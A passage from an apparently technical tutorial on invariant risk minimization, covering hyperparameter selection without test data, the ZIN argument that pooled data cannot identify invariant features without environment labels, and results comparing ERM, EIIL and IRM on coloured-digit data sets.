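A separate validation environment can help if it resembles the test environment. Galstyan and colleagues measured the correlation between validation and test accuracy during training. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 on their version of Colored MNIST, depending on the method, but there was almost no correlation on the lymph node images.

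Choosing by the training objective can also fail, as it did for IRMv1 when Kamath and colleagues ran it on the original Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute another suggestion to Krueger and colleagues, which is to tune on all the environments of a different data set. This helps only if the two data sets need similar settings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They allow selection on test data only if the result is labelled "oracle" and the number of tries is limited. A good score under a selection rule that doesn't use test data shows that the whole procedure worked on that test, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen model is invariant.

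### Why pooled data are not enough

All the checks based on comparisons require knowing which environment each example came from. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this information is necessary unless the researcher adds other assumptions.

Their example has two input bits. In the pooled data, the first matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%, with independent errors. In one explanation, the first bit is invariant, and the second matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In another, the second bit is invariant, and the first matches 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. If the environments are the same size, both explanations give identical pooled data, so no algorithm can tell from those data which bit to keep. Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example by showing that whenever the spurious features are related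 to the label, another process produces the same pooled distribution but has different invariant features, including some of the original spurious ones.

Lin, Tan and colleagues confirmed the problem on two data sets of coloured digits. The digit is invariant in the first, and the colour is invariant in the second. Environment inference (EIIL), a method by Creager and colleagues, groups the examples by itself, using an ordinary model's mistakes.

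| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, digit invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL works when the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature, because the model's mistakes then show where that feature misleads. If the model relies on the invariant feature instead, EIIL discards the invariant feature. Its success on the first data set therefore depended on the assumption that the ordinary model relied on the spurious feature, which nobody can check from the pooled data.

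Lin, Tan and colleagues use extra information, such as the time or place of collection, to divide the data into groups that make the invariance penalty as large as possible, and they give conditions under which this finds the invariant features. The extra information must be related to the changes in the spurious features, because a random division would only produce more copies of the same environment.

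A similar ambiguity can remain even when the environments are known. In the earlier example, the digit and the stamp each have the same reliability in both training environments. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well: only the digit is stable, or only the stamp is. Knowing how the images were produced, or collecting some in which the stamp changes, could settle the question, but further analysis of the same data could not.
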